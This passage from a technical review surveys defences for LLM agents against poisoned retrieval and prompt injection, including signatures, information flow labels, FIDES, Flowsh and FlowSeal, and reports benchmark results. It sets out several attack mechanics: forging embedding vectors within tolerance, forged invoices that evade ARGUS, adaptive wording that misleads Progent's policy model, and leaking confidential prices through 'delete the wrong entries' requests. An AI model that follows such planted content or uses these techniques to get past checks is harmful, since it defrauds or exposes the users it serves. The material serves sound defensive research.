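**An attestation doesn't prove that the content suits the task.** A genuine contract with the supplier's French subsidiary is the wrong contract for an invoice from the German one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a similar problem with British building rules, where several official editions of a provision can exist at once. Two of the test questions asked which official document a value belonged to. The system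 failed to name the governing document for either question, in all three versions of its index. Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake is easy to make because every edition is authentic. It can also be hard to tell which document an agent relied on. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that passages an answer doesn't cite may have shaped it, even when all the retrieved documents are authentic and all the citations are real.

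### When the vectors don't match the text

A data owner who reads every passage before signing can still sign something harmful, because they don't read the vectors that accompany the text. On the Raspberry Pi, verifying the pack took milliseconds, but computing vectors for its 950 passages took 28.8 minutes, so publishers have good reason to include precomputed vectors. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies an insider who pairs harmless text with vectors chosen so that the text is retrieved for unrelated questions.

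The receiver can recompute the vectors and compare them with the ones in the pack. They won't match exactly, because different processors round numbers differently and a compressed encoder deviates further, so the receiver has to tolerate some difference. That tolerance is what the attacker can exploit. Suppose a question's vector lies at an angle of 40 degrees to the right passage and 44 degrees to the closest wrong one. If the receiver tolerates a deviation of 5 degrees, the insider can move the wrong passage to 39 degrees, and it will rank first. In general, let θ_right and θ_wrong be those two angles and α the tolerance. The attack can succeed when

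θ_wrong − θ_right < α

The gap is often only a few degrees. With one encoder, the median gap was 5.2 degrees on a large set of questions for which the right passage normally ranked first. A tolerance of about 2.6 degrees left 24.6 per cent of those questions open to attack, and a tolerance of 8.1 degrees left 74.9 per cent.

The researchers then added a note to the pack saying that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave the note suitable vectors. When the receiver allowed a deviation of 25.3 degrees, roughly the tolerance needed to accept a compressed encoder's output, the note reached the model for 94 of 100 questions. Correct answers fell from 75 to 39, and refusals rose from 13 to 50. At a tolerance of 2.6 degrees, the note reached the model for only two questions and did almost no damage, because most of the questions were on a different subject from the note.

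Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose closing this gap for compressed vectors by having the receiver accept only differences that its own calculation identifies as rounding, and then store its own version instead of the publisher's. A company with ordinary servers could also close the gap by skipping the publisher's vectors and computing everything itself.

False text is much harder to detect. In the same study, a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another scored 0.18 at detecting altered facts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an edit changed one fact in an otherwise identical sentence, the model tended to judge that the new sentence followed from the old one. A different method, which looked for new passages suspiciously similar to existing ones, scored 0.998 but failed if the attacker reworded the whole passage.

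### What attestation rules out

Still, a signature is a serious obstacle to the outsider in the purchasing example, who can't sign as the supplier without its private key, however well they write. *RAGSentinel* (2026) observes that a defence which examines only the text relies on something the attacker controls, since an attacker can always write a more fluent or plausible passage.

Signatures also help trace a lie to its publisher. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes RAG-Forensics, a system that traces a malicious answer back to the passages responsible for it. If those passages are signed, the company can identify the publisher, stop accepting its key and withdraw everything else signed with it. The publisher can't easily deny signing the passages, although it may claim that somebody stole the key.

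A signature would help most when every other check has passed. *ARGUS* describes a defence, also called ARGUS, that audits the reasons for an agent's actions. It targets attacks that fit the user's task. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill contains a planted line about an extra service charge, a rule that permits payments will let the extra payment through.

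ARGUS keeps a graph of what the agent has read and done, and how each step led to others. A small language model divides each new text into pieces and marks those that conflict with the task or lack support in what the agent read earlier. It would mark the service charge if the bill cited a company policy that the agent had never looked up. Before any consequential action, ARGUS traces each argument, such as the payee or the amount, to the text it came from. If an argument depends on a marked piece, ARGUS checks whether the unmarked text alone would justify it. Finally, it compares the whole action with limits drawn from the user's request.

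The designers built 320 attacks on banking, travel, workspace and messaging tasks and ran them against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| | No defence | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Attack success rate, attackers who knew the defence | – | 5.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 38.4% | 34.1% |

The low success rate of informed attackers is encouraging, but people rewrote each attack and the researchers ran it once, which is a weaker test than the automated searches that Nasr and colleagues used to break twelve other defences. Rewriting also raised the success rate of attacks hidden in messages between agents from 2.5 to 15.0 per cent. ARGUS stopped most of the theft, but the agent finished only about a third of its tasks while under attack.

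One of the rewritten attacks that got past ARGUS was a forged invoice. It was the only evidence about which account to pay, so the payment followed logically from what the agent had read, and ARGUS did not flag it. *ARGUS* treats this as a failure in the data and calls for signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons between records. Requiring a signature would have stopped this invoice before the agent read it, provided the forger had no access to the supplier's key.

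The requirement only helps if it is strict. If the company prefers signed invoices but still pays unsigned ones, the forger will send an unsigned one. Some small suppliers may be unable to sign, so the company would need a record of which suppliers do, and the harness would have to refuse unsigned invoices from those that do.

### Signed pages for agents on the web

An agent that looks up an unfamiliar supplier relies on web pages from publishers that have no contract with the company. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes ATML, a page format for agents that includes a signed record of each page's origin. The record would identify the publisher, contain a hash of the text and link to the page's sources, each with its own record. It would also declare how closely people had supervised the writing, from level 0 for AI-generated text that nobody reviewed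 to level 3 for text written entirely by people. A separate part of the page would set out the terms of use, such as a ban on training models on the page.

Bandara and colleagues concede that a publisher can sign a false declaration, but argue that the signature makes the falsehood traceable to the publisher, and that whoever manages the keys can revoke the publisher's key, which removes trust from all its pages at once. This would deter a newspaper, which has a reputation to lose, but hardly someone who can register a new name and key the next day. The scheme is a proposal, with no experiment to show how publishers would behave.

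The supervision levels have another weakness. Agents are supposed to give level 3 the most weight on questions of fact, but people can write false pages without help. The BBC journalist's false page about his hot-dog-eating championship would have qualified for level 3 if he wrote it himself, and his signature would have been genuine.

Parts of the technology exist. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard defines three ways to attach a signed record to text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The record goes into the code of a web page or into a comment or header in a structured file. In plain text, it consists of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. These characters might help when a clerk pastes text into a chat and the harness can't otherwise determine its origin. But if the clerk copies only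 one paragraph, the text will either lose the record or no longer match its hash. Filtering out invisible characters is a reasonable precaution against hidden commands, but it would also remove the record.

### Authenticated prompts and context

Signatures can also protect an agent's own instructions and history. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, start from the fact that an agent breaks a request into smaller instructions as it works, and that planted text can influence any of them. In their system every such instruction carries a signature, a link to the instruction it came from, a copy of the user's original request and a policy. The policy for each new instruction is the intersection of three others:

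new policy = parent's policy ∩ tool's policy ∩ company's policy

Each step can remove permissions but never add them. If a clerk's request doesn't allow access to the payroll file, no later instruction can grant it.

They protect the history with a chain of hashes. After step *n*, the system computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ *s* ‖ *r*)

where *s* is the signature that authorized the step, *r* is its result and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Since each hash depends on the one before, nobody can later insert a sentence into the record, such as a claim that the user is an administrator, without breaking the chain. A sequence number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signed request.

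The system also uses attestations about the agent's work. A tool can sign a statement that it has completed a step, and a policy can require that statement before the next step runs. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets data leave the company only after a signed statement that the software has anonymized it. For the purchasing agent, the payment tool could require a signed approval. This is better than relying on the model to report that somebody approved the payment, because planted text that tricks the model into reporting an approval still can't produce the signature.

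Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends. The system reportedly detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms, and the work on tool calls reports the same for 174 test cases. The categories are supposed to be exhaustive, but they don't include a plausible false fact from a permitted source. If *r* in the formula is a forged invoice, the chain will preserve the forged account number and report no tampering. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and that it can't determine whether a policy is complete. The method would block a payment to the forged account only if someone had written a policy listing the accounts the agent may pay.

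### An attacker who chooses the signed route

To test a rule that admits only signed documents, a company might run it on a collection of known attacks. Suppose the collection contains 100 poisoned documents, of which 90 arrived unsigned and 10 came through publishers with valid signatures. The rule removes the 90 unsigned documents, so the company will report that it stops 90 per cent of poisoned documents.

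An attacker who has read the report needs only a few documents, perhaps five for one question as in the pack experiment, and will try to send them all through a signed publisher.

| | Poisoned documents | Signed | Admitted | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test collection | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Attacker who uses the signed route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The share of documents that gets through is the share with a valid signature. Whoever assembled the test collection determined that share, but in an attack the attacker determines it. The rule doesn't test whether a document is poisoned, so its success in the test doesn't show how well it would work against an attack.

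He observed this in the experiment on building rules. Without a defence, planting five passages per question produced the attacker's answer for 33 of 150 questions. One layer of the defence withheld passages from any document that wasn't on a list of approved files and their hashes. It didn't examine what the documents said, and it also withheld a genuine amendment that nobody had added to the list. The filter didn't block all text from unlisted documents, because the system had built a graph of facts from all its documents and the descriptions in the graph carried no record of their source. The amendment's wording reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 cases, and planted text got through by the same route. He therefore recommends checking documents before the system indexes them.

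The count understates the value of signatures, because most attackers can't get a document signed. If only one attacker in 50 can steal a key, bribe an insider or get a careless publisher to sign something unread, the rule stops the other 49. A test on a random mix of documents would not have shown this benefit either. The company would do better to find out how many people can sign, how they store their keys and whether anyone reads the content before signing it.

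The risk of accepting a bad signature rises with the number of signers. Suppose the company accepts signatures from 200 suppliers, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of losing its key or employing a dishonest signer. If these risks are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one supplier that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The company can limit the damage by accepting each supplier's key only for that supplier's own invoices, so that someone who steals a coffee supplier's key can't use it to change where the company pays its rent.

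## Tracking what has influenced an agent

A signature check doesn't track how a document is used after the harness admits it. The model reads the signed contract, an unsigned email and the clerk's request as one text, and any of them may have influenced the payment it requests. The model's output doesn't show which ones did. Information flow control addresses this by labeling data, copying the labels to everything derived from it, and checking them before an action. The system only has to track whether the email could have influenced the payment, so it doesn't need to detect whether the email was hostile.

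### Labels that combine

The theory goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In this approach, as Girrens and Wang summarize it, every value has a security class, and information may move somewhere only if the ordering of the classes permits it. The ordering is a lattice, in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from *x* and *y* carries the join of their labels:

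label(derived from *x* and *y*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For integrity, "untrusted" is the more restrictive label, because an agent may do less with untrusted data. So

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A report that combines the contract with a stranger's email is untrusted, however little of it came from the email.

For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data. Costa and colleagues give the case of a text *x* that A, B and C may read and a text *y* that B, C and D may read:

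{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A may not read the combination because it could reveal *y*, and D may not because it could reveal *x*. Each join keeps the list of readers the same or shortens it, while the list of possible writers grows.

Kenneth Biba's integrity rules (1977) turn such labels into limits on what a program may do. Narisetty and colleagues describe two of these rules. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. The purchasing agent needs both. The first makes the model untrusted once it reads a stranger's email, and the second stops it from authorizing a payment from then on.

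These labels record what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. In an example from Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent copies a tool's name from a trusted list, but chooses that tool because of text an attacker planted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions to their causes, likewise concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

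Whether untrusted text is dangerous can also depend on where the agent puts it. An agent can safely copy the word "approved" from an email into a comment, but not into the field that records whether somebody has approved a payment. Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, checks each field of a tool call separately and also checks whether anything untrusted led the agent to make the call. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and CXI let no unauthorized field or action through.

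### How FIDES hides text from the model

The simplest way to apply these rules to an agent is to keep one label for its whole context. Opening a single email then makes the context untrusted, and the agent can't make any payments for the rest of the task. This is very cautious, but nobody can reliably tell from the outside which parts of the context a model drew on. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the context trusted for longer by holding untrusted text outside it. It works in four steps.

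1. **Label the results.** Every tool result arrives with integrity and confidentiality labels.
2. **Hide what would lower trust.** If part of a result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents.
3. **Query the hidden text.** If the task depends on the contents, the main model can put a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the label of the text it came from. The main model can require a fixed format, such as yes or no.
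4. **Check the call.** When the main model requests a tool call, FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents and compares the labels with the company's policy. It runs the call only if the policy permits it.

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model never reads the emails. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a request, and reads only the yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, a further query extracts the date and the participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A command hidden in the emails may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't act on the command, and its yes or no answer can't contain an instruction to the main model.

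FIDES includes the format of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, while free text has no such limit. A company can therefore let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action but not let free text do so. This exception to the strict rule carries a risk, because an attacker who fools the quarantined model can still change a no into a yes.

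The main model can also read a variable directly. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the agent is no longer allowed to take many of the actions it could take before.

### The two policies applied to an invoice

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The first, trusted action, allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. If the decision to make the call has the integrity label ℓ₀ and its arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then

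ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted

The permitted-flow policy applies when a call sends information somewhere. If *S* is the set of people who may read the information and *R* is the set who will receive it, then every recipient must be a permitted reader:

*R* ⊆ *S*

Suppose the clerk asks the purchasing agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent takes the account number from the contract and the amount from the invoice.

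| Part of the payment | Source | Integrity | Trusted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk's request | Trusted | Passes |
| Account number | Contract | Trusted | Passes |
| Amount | Invoice in the inbox | Untrusted | Fails |

Applied strictly, the policy blocks the payment whether the invoice is genuine or forged. But FIDES can set a different standard for each argument. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. The company could similarly require a trusted decision and a trusted account number, and accept an untrusted amount up to the price in the contract. An account number from a forged invoice would fail the check. A false amount could still pass, but the money would go to the real supplier and could not exceed the agreed price.

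Permitted flow protects the contract itself. Only legal and accounts staff are on the contract's list of readers, so the agent could not email its price to a rival, even if a planted command caused the model to try. The agent also could not confirm the price to the supplier that signed the contract until somebody added that supplier to the list.

Permitted flow limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still trigger actions that don't send data to the wrong person. Trusted action alone allows the agent to send data to someone who isn't on the reader list, but only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The company can then assume that the user intended the disclosure. For calls that send out sensitive data, the company can require both policies.

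### What FIDES achieved in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, together with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, and excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables cut the number to 21. The remaining attacks worked because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded.

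That zero is largely due to the test's setup. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could benefit from a wrong label. The checks' effect on task completion is more informative. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged across the four environments.

| Model and system | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
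|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
| o1, ordinary agent | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early reasoning model. Compared with an agent that had no checks, FIDES completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1.

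Both models are old. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and o1 did better, so part of the loss would probably disappear with a current model. But some of the loss comes from the tasks. In banking, 44 per cent of the tasks are data dependent, compared with only 5 per cent in office work. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and act on its contents. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the checks block the payment however good the model is.

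The tests also left out some of what the purchasing agent would need. For the payment tool, FIDES checked the label of the decision to pay but not the labels of the arguments, so a forged account number that the model passed along unread would have satisfied the policy. The tested version also left out the fixed-format answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

A label check can't establish that an agent had good evidence for its decision. In one successful run, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never opened the untrusted transaction descriptions. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, even though the evidence was thin.

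### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested most systems of this kind mainly on attacks that predate them, as was also true of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. In June 2026, Narisetty's team therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent. Like the systems that track influence, Progent enforces its rules outside the agent's model, but it doesn't track influence itself.

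The model that writes Progent's rules, and may widen them as the agent works, is the one component an attacker can try to mislead. The adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already approved step so that this model would permit it. The researchers tested the attack on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated the whole test three times.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
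|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Mean attack success* | *25.8%* | *4.2%* | *2.6%* |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to carry out the request, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers tried only one attack template, with no automated search. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security product on the same principle. The result is encouraging, but the test was far less demanding than those that broke the twelve defences. Progent's drawbacks are clearer. It cut the share of tasks completed under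 attack by two fifths and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Researchers can avoid the problem of weak attacks by assuming that the attacker already controls the model, which leaves only the checks to test. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with a system called Elba. An agent in Elba acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. Elba rejects any program whose type the policy doesn't allow. An existing library then tracks labels while the program runs, and any part of the agent that reads outside text drops to the trust level of that text.

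Zhou and colleagues ran the 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks against four newer models: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Every model resisted every attack, even with the policies off. To test the policies, the researchers then simulated a takeover. When part of the agent read planted text, they replaced that part's instructions with the text. Depending on the model, between 16 and 42 per cent of attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. But the policies also cut the share of user tasks completed from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which has a model write the plan before it reads any outside data, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack. When Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and Elba on the Slack tasks with policies on, CaMeL completed only about half as many as Elba.

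### Labels for shell commands

Many agents work through a shell, where a command can run any program on the computer. The text of a command isn't enough to predict which files the program will read or where it will send them, so *Flowsh* (November 2026) watches each command as it runs. It records every file the command opens and every website it contacts, and joins their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the policy check. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall data once a server has received it.

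The designers ran 17 tasks, such as triaging software issues and planning a week from messages and a calendar, three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. In 19 attack scenarios built on these tasks, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the planted text reached it. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve a blocked action.

| System | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
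|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Usual limits on files and websites | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict limits on files and websites | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Labels on the agent only | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0.0% |

Flowsh completed more tasks than any other system that stopped every attack. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. Most of its failures were in tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data, where it completed 6 of 27 runs (22.2 per cent). The purchasing agent belongs in this group because it reads strangers' emails and a confidential contract.

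With somebody available to approve blocked actions, Flowsh completed 88.2 per cent of the tasks and asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task. The unrestricted system, which in this test had to ask before every call it couldn't guarantee was safe, completed 96.1 per cent and asked 6.7 times. On Terminal-Bench, a separate set of shell tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals. The approver in these tests never made a mistake, so the figures measure how often Flowsh interrupts somebody, not how well that person would decide. Completed tasks also took 17 to 34 per cent longer with Flowsh.

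### Rules about the rows behind a result

Databases can track influence far more precisely than this, because a query specifies exactly how its result comes from the stored rows. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow control, in which the database enforces rules about which rows may contribute to a result. Suppose a query joins the contract *a* to two delivery notes, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and adds up what the company owes. The provenance of the total is

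*a* × *b*₁ + *a* × *b*₂

where × means that the query used two rows together and + means that it combined the results. A rule could require every term to include a delivery note.

Access rights can't express some rules about how information is used. Summers and colleagues give the example of public statistics that must combine data from at least three people. An analyst may read every row but may not publish a figure based on only one or two people. Tracking influence also limits users' ability to infer forbidden facts from permitted ones, at least where somebody has anticipated the inference.

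DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind this work, illustrates it with an agent that enters tax deductions. American law lets businesses deduct only half the cost of meals, so one rule drops any entry that comes from a meal receipt and deducts more than half the cost. Another rule requires every expense to come from an actual receipt. If the agent makes up an expense, the database rejects it even if the values match a real receipt, because the query didn't read that receipt. For the purchasing agent, a similar rule could require every payment record to come from a delivery note.

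The database enforces the rules by rewriting the agent's query to include the check. DAPLab reports that the check lengthens a 100-millisecond query to 100.11 milliseconds. When the group asked two frontier models to judge whether queries broke the rule on meals, neither scored above 50 per cent. GPT 5.5 scored 50 per cent by rejecting every query, half of which were valid.

Like the other systems, this one depends on its inputs, so a forged receipt already in the receipts table satisfies the rule. Data flow control also doesn't yet work across multiple steps of an agent's work. If the agent copies receipts into a temporary table and later creates expenses from that table, the database no longer connects the expenses to the receipts. DAPLab is working to extend the rules across tool calls and turns.

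### Confidential text after retrieval

An agent that is allowed to read confidential information can still leak it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders get private information from someone's agent by making the request look like ordinary work. One method works without the agent writing anything confidential. For example, a rival supplier could send the purchasing agent a list of five possible contract prices and ask it to delete the incorrect ones, which would leave only the real price in the list.

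The researchers tested their own system, FlowSeal, and five other defences in a simulated office, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked with FlowSeal and with one of the other defences, an elaborate prompt from earlier work that tells the agent to verify who is asking and get the data subject's consent.

| Method | Prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
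| Ask the agent to fill in part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete incorrect entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Send the request by email and collect the data elsewhere | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The prompt failed because its rules were triggered by requests for information, and the agent didn't recognize these as requests. FlowSeal doesn't need the agent to recognize them. It labels each record with its owner and permitted recipients, and a summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on. Software outside the agent then intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

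When the researchers removed that separate model and blocked everything addressed to unknown recipients, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. Labels alone were too coarse, since nearly any reply comes from a context that contains something private. With the model in place, the agent completed 72.4 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 44.7 per cent under the prompt. But the final decision is then a model's judgement, which is why a few items still leaked. The researchers did not test prompt injection, so the low figures don't cover an agent that is following planted commands.

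FlowSeal also prevented many legitimate disclosures. In another test, the agent was supposed to share information once the people concerned had consented, which they would do if asked. The agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal, so 32.7 per cent of the items reached the person who had legitimately requested them, compared with 61 to 86 per cent with four of the other defences.

### Limits of label tracking

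Checks on tool calls can't stop an attack that only misleads the clerk, for example through a false summary of a contract. One of the AgentDojo attacks makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues didn't count it as a successful injection, because the agent took no action and disclosed nothing. They point out that the recommendation would still carry an untrusted label, which the interface could show to the user. The system could also refuse to show any answer based on untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't summarize an email.

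Labels also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if a fixed sequence of tool calls runs on two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider sees the same effects. This doesn't limit how the secrets influence which sequence the agent runs. Suppose the agent has a confidential budget and accepts any offer below it. The supplier learns from each acceptance or refusal on which side of the offer the budget lies. By halving the range each time, the supplier can identify one of 1,024 possible budgets with ten offers. A stronger guarantee would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially bar the agent from making any call with visible effects after reading something secret.

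Labels also spread, as they do in an agent's memory, and coarse tracking restricts data more than necessary. Flowsh gives one label to everything from a website such as GitHub, whoever wrote it. If a command writes a file and then opens a confidential one, Flowsh marks the first file confidential too, although the secret can't have influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a partial remedy from earlier research, which identifies the messages that influenced a model's response and generates the response again from those alone. The new response is of similar quality, and its label can be less restrictive because the model didn't see the other messages.

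The hardest tasks are those in which outside text has to determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. Reducing an email to a yes or no limits what an attacker can convey, but if the clerk has asked the agent to pay every bill that is due, a false "yes" is enough to trigger a payment. A trusted register can supply the account number and the contract can cap the amount, but only the invoice shows how much the supplier is asking for this month. A person or a rule has to accept that untrusted figure before the agent can pay.

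## Deciding when to trust a document: endorsement, agreement among sources and human approval

Strict integrity labels block some legitimate user requests. *ARGUS* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "do what Alice asked in her email". If the agent may treat the email only as data, it can't carry out the request, because only the email describes the action. The purchasing agent has a milder version of this problem with the amount on every invoice.

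### Endorsement, approval and declassification

Endorsement means deliberately relabeling untrusted data as trusted. If the clerk endorses an email, the agent can read it and still make payments, because the agent's context remains trusted. Approval is narrower because the clerk permits only one tool call, such as a payment of $400, and the email that prompted it stays untrusted. Declassification relaxes confidentiality by letting more people learn a piece of data, as when the legal department allows the agent to tell a supplier the price in its contract.

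In principle, endorsing an email releases nothing confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that relaxing its integrity rules leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. A program has to state each endorsement explicitly, so an auditor can find every place where it relaxes the rules. Some other systems separate integrity from confidentiality less cleanly.

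### One endorsement in place of ten approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten separate calls, whereas endorsing the email lets the agent do all ten tasks alone.

Their system, Prudentia, adds this option to FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the model. Prudentia also tells the model which tools have restrictions. Before opening hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make next. It then either asks the user to endorse the text or, if it only has to write a summary, can open the text without an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether a disclosure is appropriate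 depends heavily on the situation. They think people should approve each disclosure individually.

They also propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. If *v* is the number of times a person has to step in during a task, then

human load = sum of *v* over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = share of all tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made secure agents look worse than they are. Those studies reported the secure agent's task completion rate (TCR) as TCR@0, which counts only the tasks an agent completes alone, but compared it with an ordinary agent that needed no permission for anything. Real products often ask for approval before consequential actions. The table gives Kolluri and colleagues' results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, with an ordinary agent that must ask for such approval.

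| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with unlimited help | Human load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, asks only when a label check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needs a model that plans well. With the older GPT-4o, its human load was three times that of FIDES, and it completed only 42.5 per cent of tasks alone, compared with 50.3 per cent for FIDES.

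On WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use simulated websites, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of tests, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human help. But the users' tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote, so the WASP result is weak evidence about endorsement. The AgentDojo figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the person always answers correctly.

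### The cost of a mistaken endorsement

Suppose an email contains ten fraudulent payment requests, and the clerk has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the fraud each time the agent asks. With separate approvals, the clerk will let through about one payment on average before noticing and stopping the task. With a single endorsement, the agent asks only once, and a clerk who misses the fraud releases all ten payments, so the average loss is five payments.

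The endorsed email can also cause actions the clerk never considered, because the harness no longer treats a command hidden in it as untrusted. Under Prudentia's policy, an agent with a trusted context may even send data to people not on the list of permitted readers. A mistaken endorsement could therefore disclose the contract as well as release the money.

A narrower endorsement limits this damage. *PerMIT: Securing Persistent Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), whose system is not the PERMIT used for medical records, ties each endorsement to one value and one tool. A clerk who endorses an account number for the payment tool has not endorsed the rest of the email. But the endorsement lasts as long as the system keeps its copy of the value, so if the clerk endorses a wrong account number, a payment could go to it every month.

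### How carefully people check

Several human approvals are safer than a single endorsement only if the person reads what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

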